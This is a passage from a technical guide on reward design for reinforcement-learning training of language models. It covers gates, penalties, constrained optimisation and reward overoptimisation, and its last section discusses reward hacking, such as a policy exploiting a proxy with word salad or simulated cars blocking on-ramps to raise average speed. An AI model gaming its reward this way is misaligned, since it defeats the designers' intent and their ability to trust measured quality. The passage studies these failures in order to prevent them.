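This gives 0.98 at 100 words, 0.88 at 110, 0.50 at 120 and 0.12 at 130. With the same scores, the best length is now about 100 words. But a story of 115 words, which obeys the rule, loses 27% of its score. BoTorch, Meta's software library for optimising expensive experiments, uses gates of this shape, with a steepness setting in place of the 5. At the default setting of 0.001, the gate is almost a step function.

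### When breaking a rule pays

A penalty gate raises a negative score instead of lowering it, and about half of ordinary stories have negative scores when the score is a sum of z-scores. A gate of 0.5 turns a score of −0.9 into −0.45, so the story gains 0.45 by breaking the rule.

Suppose that all four stories in a GRPO group have a feature score of −0.9, and that one is overlong at 150 words and gets a gate of 0.5. Its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training makes the overlong story more likely. A hard gate is worse because it raises every negative score to zero, the score of an average story.

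The error also weakens the rule among good stories. If breaking a rule is unrelated to quality, it changes the average reward by (g − 1) times the policy's average feature score. A policy that scores as well as the reference set has an average of zero, so breaking the rule doesn't change its average reward. A policy that starts below the reference set, as a small model may, gets a higher average reward by breaking the rule. The penalty works only once the policy's average score rises above zero. Applying the gate to GRPO's advantages instead of the reward does not help, because the advantages in a group always average zero.

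The same mistake occurred in Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used language-model library. One of its settings is meant to make a model more likely to end its text as the text gets longer, by multiplying the score of the end-of-text symbol by a growing factor. When that score was negative, multiplying it made the model less likely to stop. The developers corrected this in 2023 with *Fix ExponentialDecayLengthPenalty negative logits issue*.

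*POLARIS*, as printed, has a version of the error in its length factor. The reward subtracts the penalties from the gated quality score, then multiplies the result by the square root of the story's length relative to its target, with a floor of 0.15. The team added this factor because short stories gave the judge fewer sentences to find fault with. But an empty output has no quality score and incurs penalties of 1.8, so the factor raises its reward from −1.8 to −0.27. That is better than the −0.37 given to a story of the right length with no repetition that the judge rates −40 on a scale from −159 to 108. The effect on training was probably small, because the starting model's stories averaged between 31 and 41 at the lengths used in training, though those ratings came from a different judge.

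### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies to three invented stories with feature scores of 0.9 (good), 0 (average) and −0.9 (weak). Each story appears once following the rule and once breaking it. The gate is 0.5 for methods that use one.

| Method | Good, keeps | Good, breaks | Average, keeps | Average, breaks | Weak, keeps | Weak, breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the raw score | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
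| Replace negatives with 0, then multiply | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic, then multiply | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Exponential, then multiply | 2.46 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Multiply if positive, divide if negative | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 |
| Subtract 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.90 | −1.60 |
| Add 3, multiply, subtract 3 | 0.90 | −1.05 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.90 | −1.95 |

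Replacing negative scores with zero stops rule-breaking from raising the reward, but it gives every below-average story the same reward. A policy that writes mostly weak stories at first would get little signal for improving them.

Dividing negative scores by the gate ensures that the penalty lowers them. Modular's *apply penalties to logits* documents a similar rule for discouraging repeated words, which divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies the others by it. With the gate, the penalty is small for scores near zero. An average story loses nothing for breaking the rule, and a story at 0.02 loses only 0.01. Average stories are the most common, so the penalty is weakest where it applies most often. Dividing also fails with a hard gate, because the gate is zero.

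The logistic and exponential functions both make every score positive, so a gate below 1 always lowers the reward, but they rank the stories differently. With the logistic function, the good story that breaks the rule scores lower than the average story that follows it (0.36 against 0.50). With the exponential, the good story still scores higher (1.23 against 1.00), because the function has no upper limit and a high enough score can outweigh the penalty.

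Multiplying e^S by 0.5 gives e^(S − 0.69), so it ranks stories exactly as subtracting 0.69 from the feature score S would. The spacing between rewards differs, though, and spacing matters under GRPO. The exponential turns the feature score of 3.10 for the word salad from the section on scaling into 22, and the ordinary story's 0.68 into 2.0. The logistic function turns the same scores into 0.96 and 0.66. The word salad still scores higher, but the logistic function preserves more of the differences among the other stories in its group than the exponential does.

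BoTorch handles objectives that can be negative by adding a constant before the gate and subtracting it afterwards. In the table, this places every story that breaks the rule below every story that follows it. The constant must exceed the magnitude of the most negative possible score, and a larger constant makes the penalty stronger. With a constant of 3, breaking the rule lowers the average story's score by 1.5 points, and with 10 it would lower it by 5. With 3, the good story also loses more than the weak one, 1.95 points against 1.05.

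The logistic function is a sensible default for a reward with several gates. Its output stays between 0 and 1, so a gate of 0.25 means the same thing whatever the weights, and weak stories still get different scores. However, it flattens the top of the scale, where raising the feature score from 2 to 3 adds only 0.07. The next section covers whether a given rule should be a gate, a subtracted penalty or an outright constraint.

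### The gates in *CreativeGame*

The browser-game reward from the first section has seven weighted terms and two gates. Ma and colleagues chose not to rely on a language-model judge because its scores drift to 7 out of 10 and small differences between them are noisy. They also expected that optimising a judge's score would produce games that sound creative but have no new mechanics. Their formula still includes a judge, which has 0.15 of the 0.90 in positive weights.

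As the first section showed, the total can be negative. The paper limits the judge's term to between 0 and 1 but describes no step that clips the total at zero. Even a plausible game can score below zero. For example, a reskin with no new mechanics, a creativity score of 7 and one error in the code check gets 0.09 from the judge's term and 0.08 from the runtime term, but the full penalties subtract 0.25, for a total of −0.08. Failing the runtime test then halves this to −0.04.

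The reward does not train a model's weights in this system. It updates the value of stored memories, which later help the system decide what past experience to reuse:

new value = 0.7 × old value + 0.3 × reward

The paper gives the reward's range here as −1 to 1, so negative rewards seem to be intended. In the worst case from the first section, failing the playability check raises the reward from −0.25 to −0.06. A memory with a value of 0.20 then falls to 0.12 instead of 0.065, so the system would prefer the memory from the unplayable game. Adding 0.25 to the total before the gates would fix this, because the total is never below −0.25.

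The formula also counts some faults several times. Suppose a working game has a reward of 0.60, then breaks because its canvas, the area on which it draws, is missing. The error lowers the runtime term by 0.02, and the penalty for missing basics can subtract another 0.10, leaving 0.48. Failing the runtime test halves that to 0.24. If the fault also pulls the playability score below 0.6, the other gate cuts the reward to 0.06, a tenth of the original. Because that gate has a hard threshold, a playability score of 0.59 instead of 0.60 cuts the reward by three quarters.

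Ma and colleagues call the 0.25 gate "soft" and the 0.5 gate "hard", although the soft gate cuts the reward more and neither sets it to zero. They describe the runtime gate as critical for preventing rewards for games that look creative but don't run. At 0.5, it only halves the reward for those games, so a broken game that totals 0.80 before the gate keeps 0.40 and still scores higher than a working game at 0.35.

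The results don't show whether the reward improves the games, because Ma and colleagues report no comparison with a version of the system that lacks the reward or its gates. Of the 71 families of games the system had produced, 62 contained only one version. In the published case studies, later versions changed the rules of play. A *Flappy Bird* variant, for example, went from dodging gates to a game in which a clean pass alters the gates ahead. Final versions averaged about 7.0 out of 10 for creativity and 6.5 for playability, but these scores came from the kind of judge that the paper criticises, and Ma and colleagues say they did not validate them against human judgement. The system's failure rate fell from about 10% to under 2%, which they attribute to retries and fallbacks.

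### A gate in library code

OpenEnv, a library for building reinforcement-learning environments, has a ready-made gate. It builds rewards from components that each return a number. `Gate` wraps one component and has a threshold, 1.0 by default. If the component's score is below the threshold, `Gate` returns 0, and otherwise it returns the score unchanged. It does not multiply anything else, so a designer who wants it to control the whole reward has to put it in a `Sequential`, which runs components in order and returns 0 as soon as one of them does. For the story example, the code might be:

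```
reward = Sequential(
    Gate(OpeningLine(), threshold=1.0),
    Gate(LengthInRange(), threshold=1.0),
    FeatureScore(),
)
```

A story with the wrong opening line gets 0, and the code never measures its features. This saves time when later components, such as a language-model judge, are slow.

A gate's effect depends on its position. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the library, puts a compilation gate at the front of a `Sequential` in one example, so code that does not compile gets 0. Another example, which shows how to inspect individual scores, puts the same gate inside a weighted sum, with weights of 0.2 for compiling, 0.5 for passing tests and 0.3 for style. Neatly formatted code that neither compiles nor passes a test still gets 0.3 under this scheme.

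`Sequential` causes two other problems in a composite reward. First, it returns the score of its last component instead of the product of all the scores, so a 130-word story that scored 0.625 on the length check would pass a threshold of 0.5 and keep its full feature score. Second, if `FeatureScore` returns a raw sum of z-scores, a story that follows both rules can score −0.9, which is lower than the 0 given to a story that breaks them. To use soft gates, the designer has to write a component that applies the logistic function to the feature score and multiplies the result by the gates.

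## Hard constraint or soft penalty

Multiplying the score by a gate is one of several ways to enforce a structural rule. The methods differ in what happens to a story that breaks the rule.

| Option | A story that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| Filtering | never reaches the user |
| Constrained decoding | cannot occur, because the code blocks the words that would break the rule |
| Hard gate | gets a reward of zero |
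| Soft gate | keeps a fixed share of its score, such as half |
| Additive penalty | loses a fixed amount, such as 0.5 |
| Conditioned reward | loses one part of the reward and keeps the rest |
| Constrained optimisation | loses an amount that grows for as long as too many stories break the rule |

### Enforcing a rule without the reward

A filter checks finished stories and discards the ones that fail. If a model follows the rule with probability p, at least one of n stories passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight stories, this is 83% when p is 20%, but only 8% when p is 1%.

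Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden word to zero at each step as the model writes, and rescales the others. In the invented 100-word story example, the code can insert the required opening line and let the model continue. It can also stop the story from ending before 80 words and force it to end at 120, although a forced ending may cut off a sentence.

Blocking words one at a time can also distort which kinds of stories the model produces. Suppose 90% of a model's stories begin with dialogue, and hardly any of those would end within the length limit. Filtering out the stories that run over would leave mostly stories that begin another way. Constrained decoding would still begin 90% of stories with dialogue, because no opening word is forbidden, and then cut them short.

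Liu and Tang (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, compared filtering a model's outputs with training the model on the same checks. They asked language models for melodies in ABC notation, a text format for music, and used code to check eight kinds of requirement, including key, metre, length and final note. On 300 requests with one to four requirements each, a model with 4 billion parameters met every requirement 16% of the time before this training. Choosing the best of eight attempts raised the rate to 39%, and choosing the best of 64 attempts raised it to 64%. After training with the checks as its reward, the same model reached about 80% in a single attempt.

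Filtering barely helped the untrained model on 160 harder requests with four requirements each. Its success rate rose from 4% with one attempt to 5% with the best of eight. The trained model's success rate rose from 58% to 76%, so a filter is still worth having after training.

Liu and Tang also used the filter to produce training data. They sampled melodies from the untrained model, kept the ones that passed and trained the model to imitate them. On the harder requests, this reached 16%. GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing every check and 0 otherwise reached 47% with the same number of samples. Both methods learned only from pass or fail, but GRPO also makes failed outputs less likely, whereas imitation ignores them.

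### The trade that an additive penalty permits

Suppose the designer of the story reward subtracts 0.5 from the feature score of any story outside 80 to 120 words. Semantic distance has a weight of 0.40, so breaking the length rule increases the reward if it raises semantic distance by more than 0.5 / 0.40 = 1.25 standard deviations. The threshold is 1.67 standard deviations for vocabulary diversity, which has a weight of 0.30, and 2.5 for concreteness, which has a weight of 0.20.

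The increase in distance needed to offset the violation is actually smaller, because diversity and distance tend to rise together. If they rise together as they do in the reference set, an increase of one standard deviation in distance adds 0.58 points, and an increase of 0.86 standard deviations is enough to cancel the penalty. A policy could achieve this by adding an unrelated scene that brings the story to 150 words.

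This trade is sometimes acceptable. An editor might accept 125 words for a much better story, and the size of an additive penalty sets how much better it has to be. But if the rule is absolute, the penalty has to exceed the largest possible difference between two feature scores. With z-scores clipped at −2 and +2, that difference is 4 × (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.20) = 3.6. Without clipping, the difference has no limit, so no fixed penalty is guaranteed to be large enough.

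A soft gate also lets higher feature scores make up for breaking the rule, but under different conditions. If the code maps feature scores to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function and halves the result when a story breaks the rule, breaking it raises the reward only if it more than doubles the mapped score. An average story scores 0.5 and can't double that, because the logistic function stays below 1. A weak story at 0.3 would have to pass 0.6, which takes a rise of about 3.1 standard deviations in semantic distance.

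### The same four stories under different penalties

Under GRPO, the effect of a penalty depends on the other stories in the group. For example, a group might contain four stories with positive scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, where the first and last break a rule. The table gives their advantages.

| Enforcement | 0.8, breaks | 0.6, keeps | 0.5, keeps | 0.3, breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.39 | +0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |
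| Soft gate of 0.5 | −0.07 | +1.12 | +0.52 | −1.57 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.00 | +0.97 | +0.65 | −1.62 |
| Subtract 5 | −0.90 | +1.02 | +0.98 | −1.10 |
| Hard gate | −0.99 | +1.17 | +0.81 | −0.99 |

Under the hard gate, training discourages both rule-breaking stories equally, although one is much better written. The soft gate strongly discourages the weak story but barely discourages the good one. With any gate above 0.52, the good story would get a positive advantage, and training would make it more likely despite the broken rule.

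A very large additive penalty is not equivalent to a hard gate. Subtracting 5 increases the group's standard deviation so much that, after normalization, the two stories that follow the rule are only 0.04 apart, versus 0.36 under the hard gate. The policy learns the rule from this group but almost nothing about quality.

If all four stories break the rule, the hard gate gives no signal and the soft gate gives the same advantages as no gate, for the reasons given in the previous section. So with the soft gate, the policy learns to write better stories that still break the rule. Subtracting the same amount from each story's reward has the same result.

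A sloped gate can do better in such a group, because the policy then learns something about both length and quality. The length gate from the previous section falls from 1 at 120 words to 0.25 at 140. If the four stories have 140, 135, 130 and 125 words, in the same order as before, their rewards are 0.20, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.24. The 130-word story gets the highest advantage, +1.43, while the 140-word story, which scored 0.8 before the gate, gets −1.36 because it is the longest.

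### Paying for an easy goal only after a hard one

Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, also tested conditioned rewards in their mathematics experiment, which gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, and the model earned almost all of the length reward within about 100 steps while its accuracy dropped.

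They first tried to fix this by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers to problems from AIME, a hard math competition, changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a long answer to some problem is right 40% of the time and a short one 10%. Ignoring normalisation, the long answer gets an average reward of 0.4. The short one gets 0.1 plus the weight on length, which comes to 1.1 at a weight of 1, 0.6 at 0.5 and 0.35 at 0.25. Of these weights, only 0.25 gives the long answer the higher reward.

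The conditioned version gave the length reward only if the answer was correct. In the same calculation, the short answer then scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the long answer scores higher even at a weight of 1. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy averaged over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
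| None | 68.0% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length | 68.3% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 68.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length | 70.3% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning changed the priorities as intended, but the model broke the length limit more often. With GRPO, average accuracy did not improve, and the share of overlong AIME answers rose from 2% to 29%. With GDPO, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on AIME and 1.4 points on average. Liu and colleagues also found that, once length was conditional, lowering its weight relaxed the limit steadily instead of erratically.

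In a story reward, vocabulary diversity is probably the easy goal. The designer could reward it only when nearly every sentence parses, so that a string of unrelated nouns earns nothing for its variety. However, the threshold creates the same abrupt drop in reward as a hard gate. Conditioning also makes the two rewards overlap, and correcting the weights for this overlap can make one weight negative, as it did for Olaleye and colleagues.

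### A hard gate combined with partial credit

A reward can be strict about one rule and lenient about others. Liu and Tang give zero to any output that isn't a valid melody. Otherwise the reward is

0.7 × (average credit over the requirements) + 0.3 × (1 if the melody meets all of them, otherwise 0)

Most requirements earn credit of 0 or 1, but a requirement on form, such as a tune in the pattern AABA, earns partial credit for partial repetition. With four all-or-nothing requirements, meeting three earns 0.525 and meeting all four earns 1. Each of the first three adds 0.175 and the fourth adds 0.475, which gives the policy an incentive to meet all four.

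They trained the 4-billion-parameter model for 300 updates with each version of the reward and tested it on 2,180 requests. The last column covers the 160 requests with four requirements.

| Reward | All requests | Four requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Invalid melodies can earn partial credit | 53.4% | 46.9% |
| Pass or fail only | 54.5% | 46.9% |
| Equal shares for partial credit and the bonus | 50.2% | 40.6% |
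| Partial credit only, no bonus | 55.3% | 49.4% |

The second row is the closest to a direct comparison of hard and soft enforcement. Without the full gate, an invalid melody that the software can still read earns a reward of up to 0.7, and success fell in all eight parts of the test. The strict gate belongs on validity because such outputs can meet a requirement on key or pitch range without forming a tune.

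Partial credit helped the policy start learning. During the first 50 updates, pass-or-fail scoring gave all eight melodies the same score in 55% of groups, so those groups provided no signal about the task. Partial credit cut this to 31%. Over the whole run the difference was smaller, at 72% with pass-or-fail scoring and 66% with partial credit.

These differences are less certain than they look because each row comes from one training run. The fourth row is odd because its reward, with equal shares, lies between pass-or-fail and the full reward but did worse than either. If that drop came from chance variation in training, such variation can be as large as the effects in the other rows. The paper's significance tests account for the choice of test requests but not for variation between runs. The checks also don't measure whether anyone would enjoy the melodies, and Liu and Tang warn against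 reading a compliance score as a quality score.

### Fitting the penalty to the group

The creative-writing method in *RLMR* computes a new penalty for every group, just large enough to give all rule-breaking responses a negative advantage. A group has n responses with rewards r₁ to rₙ, and k of them break a rule. The method subtracts δ from each of those k, which lowers the group's mean by kδ/n. The best rule-breaking response, with reward r_max, must end up at least γ below the new mean:

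r_max − δ ≤ (Σrᵢ − kδ)/n − γ

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (n × r_max + nγ − Σrᵢ) / (n − k)

For the four stories above, with γ = 0.05, the smallest such penalty is (3.2 + 0.2 − 2.2)/2 = 0.6. The rewards become 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3, and the advantages become −0.14, +1.00, +0.71 and −1.57. The good story that breaks the rule now has a negative advantage, and the stories in each pair are still ranked by quality.

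If every response breaks a rule, n − k is zero, so the method discards the group and samples new prompts. If the rule-breaking responses already score far below the rest, the formula gives a negative δ, which would raise their rewards. The paper requires δ to be positive, so an implementation has to enforce that separately.

A response with a negative advantage can still rank above another response. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks a rule. With γ = 1, the penalty is 4, which leaves 8, 4 and 3, so the response that breaks the rule still outranks a weaker one that follows it.

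The comparison was with a fixed average of two scores between 0 and 1, one for writing quality and one for keeping the rules. Under that average, a violation costs 0.5, as much as the whole range of writing quality. A rule-breaking response can therefore never beat one that keeps the rules, but it can still score above the mean of a group in which most responses fail, and training then reinforces it. A 32-billion-parameter model gave these results:

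| Reward | Writing quality (WritingBench) | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rules only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| Fitted penalty, no groups discarded | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| Fitted penalty, full method | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions. The fitted penalty beat the fixed average on all three measures even without the step that discards groups, although that step accounts for much of the gain in writing quality. One of the three other models scored lower on ComplexBench with the fitted penalty than with the fixed average, at 52.4% against 53.9%.

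Human judges compared responses to 200 prompts. They preferred the full method to training on writing quality alone in 45.5% of comparisons and to the fixed average in 33.5%, with ties counted separately. Neither figure matches the 72.75% win rate in the abstract. A language model checked the rules, so some of the penalised violations may not have been real. The experiments include no hard gate, which would have been a more informative baseline because it also discourages rule-breaking responses in most mixed groups.

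### A penalty that adjusts itself

In constrained optimisation, the designer sets how often the policy may break a rule, and the algorithm sets the size of the penalty. Let C(y) be 1 if story y breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let d be the largest share of stories that the designer allows to break it. The policy is trained to maximise the average reward while keeping the average of C at or below d.

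The usual method combines the two into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = average R − λ × (average C − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as the price of a violation. Training alternates between two steps. With λ fixed, the algorithm updates the policy to raise L, which amounts to ordinary training on the reward R − λC. It then updates λ in the direction that lowers L:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (observed share of violations − d))

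Here η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when more stories break the rule than the designer allows and falls when fewer do.

In a hypothetical run with a limit of 5%, η = 1 and a starting penalty weight of zero, the share of violations falls as the weight takes effect.

| Update | Stories that break the rule | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.85 |
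| 5 | 2% | 0.82 |

At λ = 0.82, breaking the length rule increases a story's reward only if it raises semantic distance by more than 2.05 standard deviations. The method thus ends with an additive penalty that controls only the average rate of violations, so an individual story can still gain reward by breaking the rule. When fewer than 5% of stories break it, λ falls, so a policy that gains from violations will tend to drift back up to that limit.

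The penalty weight λ can also oscillate. It keeps rising as long as violations exceed the limit, even if it is already high enough and the policy hasn't yet adapted to it. The policy then becomes too cautious, λ falls and violations return. A smaller η dampens the oscillation but takes longer to enforce the rule. Under GRPO, a high λ has the same side effect as subtracting 5 in the group above, because the penalty outweighs differences in quality.

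Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared their method with a constrained method that capped the score from a learned reward model. This score was a proxy for quality, and a larger model provided the gold measure. The cap was chosen by experiment. The constraint held the proxy score near the cap, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues also report instability, which they attribute to the Lagrangian approach.

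The first of those problems matters less for a structural rule such as a length limit, because the limit is meant to control word count and enforcing it does that. It matters more for a ceiling on vocabulary diversity, because stories with the same diversity can be good or terrible.

### Gates and penalties in one reward

*CommerceVibe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write product advertisements as web pages, using a reward that combines hard gates with additive penalties. A page gets −1 immediately if it has an empty body, has no visible image, or advertises a single product but leaves out the supplied photo. Text that isn't HTML gets −0.8, and a page without its closing tag gets −0.5.

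Pages that pass earn up to 50 points for readable text, visible products and a sound layout. Certain errors carry extra charges. Text that overflows its box, for instance, loses all the points for that check and another 3 for each instance. A page with fewer than ten characters of visible text loses 25 points. The reward is then

(points − 40) / 10, limited to between −1 and +1

The rule that Xu and colleagues call soft is as strict as the gates. A page that is perfect except for its missing text scores 25 points, which maps to the minimum reward of −1. The gate for an unfinished page is quite lenient, with a reward of −0.5. If an otherwise perfect page with a single product has one overflowing text box and one overlap between texts, it loses 12 points for each. That leaves 26 points and a reward of −1, so the policy would get a higher reward by omitting the closing tag. Such cases were probably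 rare, because training started from a model that already averaged 48 points on these checks without the extra deductions.

The full system adds a second reward from a model that judges the page's appearance, with half the weight each. Its score can partly make up for missing text, which brings the text penalty closer to a soft one. Tests on 1,300 advertisements gave these averages, including blind ratings by five professional designers:

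| Training | Coded checks (of 50) | Model judge (of 50) | Designers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 48.0 | 39.3 | 81.6 |
| + coded checks | 48.9 | 43.4 | 87.3 |
| + model judge | 48.5 | 41.9 | 84.4 |
| + both | 49.2 | 44.8 | 90.0 |

Coded checks alone improved the designers' ratings more than the model judge did. This is encouraging for rule-based rewards, although the starting model had already been trained on more than 28,000 examples. All the versions trained with a reward used the same hard gates, so the table can't show what the gates contributed. The evidence on the additive part of the reward is better. Removing the layout checks and their penalties lowered the layout score by 4.5 points out of 100, and removing the text checks lowered the text score by 2.2.

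### Choosing an option for each rule

None of these experiments compares a hard gate with a soft one on the same rule for stories, so the choice has to be based partly on how the methods work.

If code can satisfy the rule directly, as with the opening line, the reward doesn't need to include it. A hard gate suits rules whose violation makes the other measurements meaningless, such as a blank page or a file that no program can read. It works only if the policy already follows the rule fairly often, which the designer can measure before training. If 5% of outputs pass, a group of eight has no passing output 66% of the time, and a group of 32 has none 19% of the time. If 30% pass, a group of eight has none 6% of the time. Training on examples first, as Xu and colleagues did, can raise a low pass rate.

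A sloped gate is better when near misses are common and some misses are worse than others. Soft enforcement is also safer when the check makes mistakes. Liu and Tang found that automatic analysis of a melody's key agreed with the label on only 75% of 400 published tunes. A hard gate that required agreement would have given zero to a quarter of them. Checking only the label was no better, since a model can write the requested label whatever key the melody is in. Liu and Tang therefore required the correct label but let the analysis return either the requested key or its relative, the major or minor key that shares its notes.

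An additive penalty makes sense if the designer can say how much extra quality would justify one violation. If the target is a rate, such as no more than 5% of stories over the limit, a learned multiplier means the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty, but does have to watch for swings. Conditioning suits two goals that differ greatly in difficulty, provided the designer can accept more failures on the easier one.

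For the 100-word stories, the designer could insert the opening line in code, use the sloped gate for length during training, and filter out any story outside 80 to 120 words before a reader sees it. If the trained policy's stories fall within that range 80% of the time, two attempts are enough for 96% of requests, and three are enough for more than 99%.

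## Why a correlated reward can fail once it is optimised

A correlation between a reward and human ratings is measured on a particular set of outputs, and training changes what the policy writes. In the invented 100-word story example, the feature score correlates with reader ratings at 0.44 across 400 human stories. With correlation weights and β = 0.2, the KL-regularised optimum from the section on weights raises the average feature score by 3.3 standard deviations. Only about one human story in 2,000 scores that high, so the 0.44 correlation is no evidence of how readers would rate a typical story from the trained policy.

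If ratings keep rising with the score in that region, training improves the stories. Otherwise, past some point, the score keeps rising while quality falls, a failure called overoptimisation.

### Where the link breaks

Some disappointment is normal even when the relation holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals true quality plus independent noise. Outputs with high proxy scores are then partly good and partly lucky. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the expected quality of an output with proxy score p is

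average quality + (p − average p) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise has three times the variance of quality, a one-point gain in the proxy brings a quarter-point gain in quality. The noise reduces the gain but never makes quality fall, so a fall must have some other cause.

The reward may fail because the feature correlates with quality without causing it. Suppose that careful writers revise their stories, and that revision both varies the vocabulary and repairs weak endings. Vocabulary diversity will then correlate with ratings even if readers care only about endings. A policy that swaps plain words for synonyms raises diversity but leaves the ending weak, and ratings drop if the synonyms are also awkward. Gao and colleagues give a similar example in which longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long.

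The relation may also bend at the extremes. Suppose that average ratings follow 0.4z − 0.1z², where z is a story's semantic distance in standard deviations from the human mean. In a sample that is symmetric around zero, the squared term has no correlation with z, so the designer measures a correlation of 0.40, the same as if the relation were a straight line. Moving the policy's average to +2, where ratings peak, raises them by 0.4. Moving it to +4 returns them to their starting level, and at +5 readers like the stories less than before training. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure caused most of the declines in their experiments.

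Finally, the policy may sacrifice something that the reward does not measure. Suppose a short story has room for ten units of text, which the policy divides between description, a, and plot, b. Suppose also that the story's quality is ln a + ln b and that the reward measures only description.

| Description | Plot | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
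| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |

Quality rises at first because the starting stories had too little description. It then falls without limit as the plot shrinks towards nothing. According to Gao and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy that leaves out some features leads to an unlimited loss of quality, whatever the optimisation method.

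No cap would make synonyms improve an ending, but capping semantic distance at +2 would prevent the decline in the second example. Capping description would help in the third only if the designer already knew that the plot was getting worse.

### What a correlation can guarantee

A proxy can't fail in any of these ways if no change of policy can raise its average while lowering the average true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report in *Correlated Proxies* that a proxy meets this definition only if it is a multiple of the true reward.

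Even when a proxy ranks every story correctly, optimising it can lower average quality. For example, three stories could have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and true qualities of 0, 1.5 and 2. A policy that always writes the middle story averages 1 on the proxy and 1.5 on quality. A policy that writes the worst story 45% of the time and the best 55% of the time averages 1.1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy score but lowers quality.

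Laidlaw and colleagues consider this definition too strict to be useful. They require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate positively (r > 0) over what the policy does before training. They use the term reward hacking only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that starting policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. The two correlate under ordinary human driving. After training, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

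From the correlation they derive a lower limit on how much the true reward changes. For single outputs such as stories, the argument is short. Let P be the proxy and Q the true quality, both standardised on the starting policy's outputs. Then

P = rQ + √(1 − r²) × E

where E is the part of the proxy unrelated to quality, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The danger is that training raises P by raising E. How far the average of E can rise depends on how far the new policy, π, has moved from the starting one, π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed √χ², where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. Substituting this limit and solving for the average quality gives

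average Q ≥ (average P − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The guarantee is weak at realistic correlations, as best-of-n selection shows. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table assumes normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.44 among the model's own stories. Changes are in standard deviations.

| Stories to choose from | Rise in score | Guaranteed change in quality | Change if the relation stays linear |
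|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.03 | +0.45 |
| 8 | 1.42 | −0.45 | +0.63 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −1.48 | +0.78 |

With five or more stories, the correlation alone can't rule out that selection makes the chosen stories worse. A correlation of 0.9 would extend the guarantee to more than 50 stories. The negative figures are worst-case limits, and ordinary features will usually do much better. But reinforcement learning normally moves a policy much further than best-of-n does. The designer also has to measure r on the starting model's outputs, because the theorem doesn't cover a correlation taken from human stories.

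### Why the choice of divergence matters

The usual KL penalty averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), whereas χ² averages the ratio itself. The two differ most on outputs that the starting model almost never produced.

Suppose the starting model writes word salad once in 10,000 stories, and training raises that to one in ten. The KL divergence is about 0.60. Now suppose a second policy improves every story a little, raising the average score by 1.1 standard deviations without producing any new kind of story. Its KL divergence is also about 0.60, but its χ² divergence is about 2.3, compared with 100 for the first policy. A KL penalty is therefore about the same for the general shift and the serious exploit, while a χ² penalty is far larger for the exploit.

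Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model. A small reward model served as the proxy, and a larger one, which was more trusted and kept out of training, served as the gold measure. Each figure is the median of five runs.

| Training | Gold score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | 9.16 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty | 16.81 |
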